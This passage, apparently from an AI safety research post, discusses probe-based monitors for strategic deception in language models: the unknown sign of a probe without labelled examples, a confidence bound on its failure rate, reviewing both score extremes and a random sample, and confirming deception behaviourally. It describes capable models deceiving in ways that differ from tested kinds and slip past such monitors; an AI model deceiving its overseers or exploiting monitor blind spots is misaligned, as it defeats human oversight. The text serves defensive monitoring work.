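Without such labels, developers can't measure the monitor's AUROC on the behaviour or confirm its sign. They can still measure how often it raises an alarm on ordinary responses, and report the known kinds of deception on which its sign held. Success on those kinds is only modest evidence about a new one. Suppose a probe kept its sign on all ten kinds tested. Even if the next kind were a random draw from the same population, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Strategic deception by a capable model is unlikely to resemble a random draw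 from the kinds researchers can easily produce.

Developers can also make the monitor depend less on its sign. If they can review 1% of responses, they could take the 0.5% with the highest scores and the 0.5% with the lowest. This loses some sensitivity if the original sign is right, but it may find deceptive responses if the sign is wrong. They should also review a random sample of the remaining responses, because a probe unrelated to the behaviour would give most deceptive responses scores between those extremes.

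A high score from such a monitor is a reason to investigate. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people would not take strong action because of a suspicious pattern of probe scores, even if the method had excellent support, and that the evidence must ultimately show behaviour they can understand. Developers could, for example, rerun a flagged task with one motive for deception removed and see whether the model acts differently. Any deception they confirm this way would also give them their first labelled examples for checking the probe's sign.
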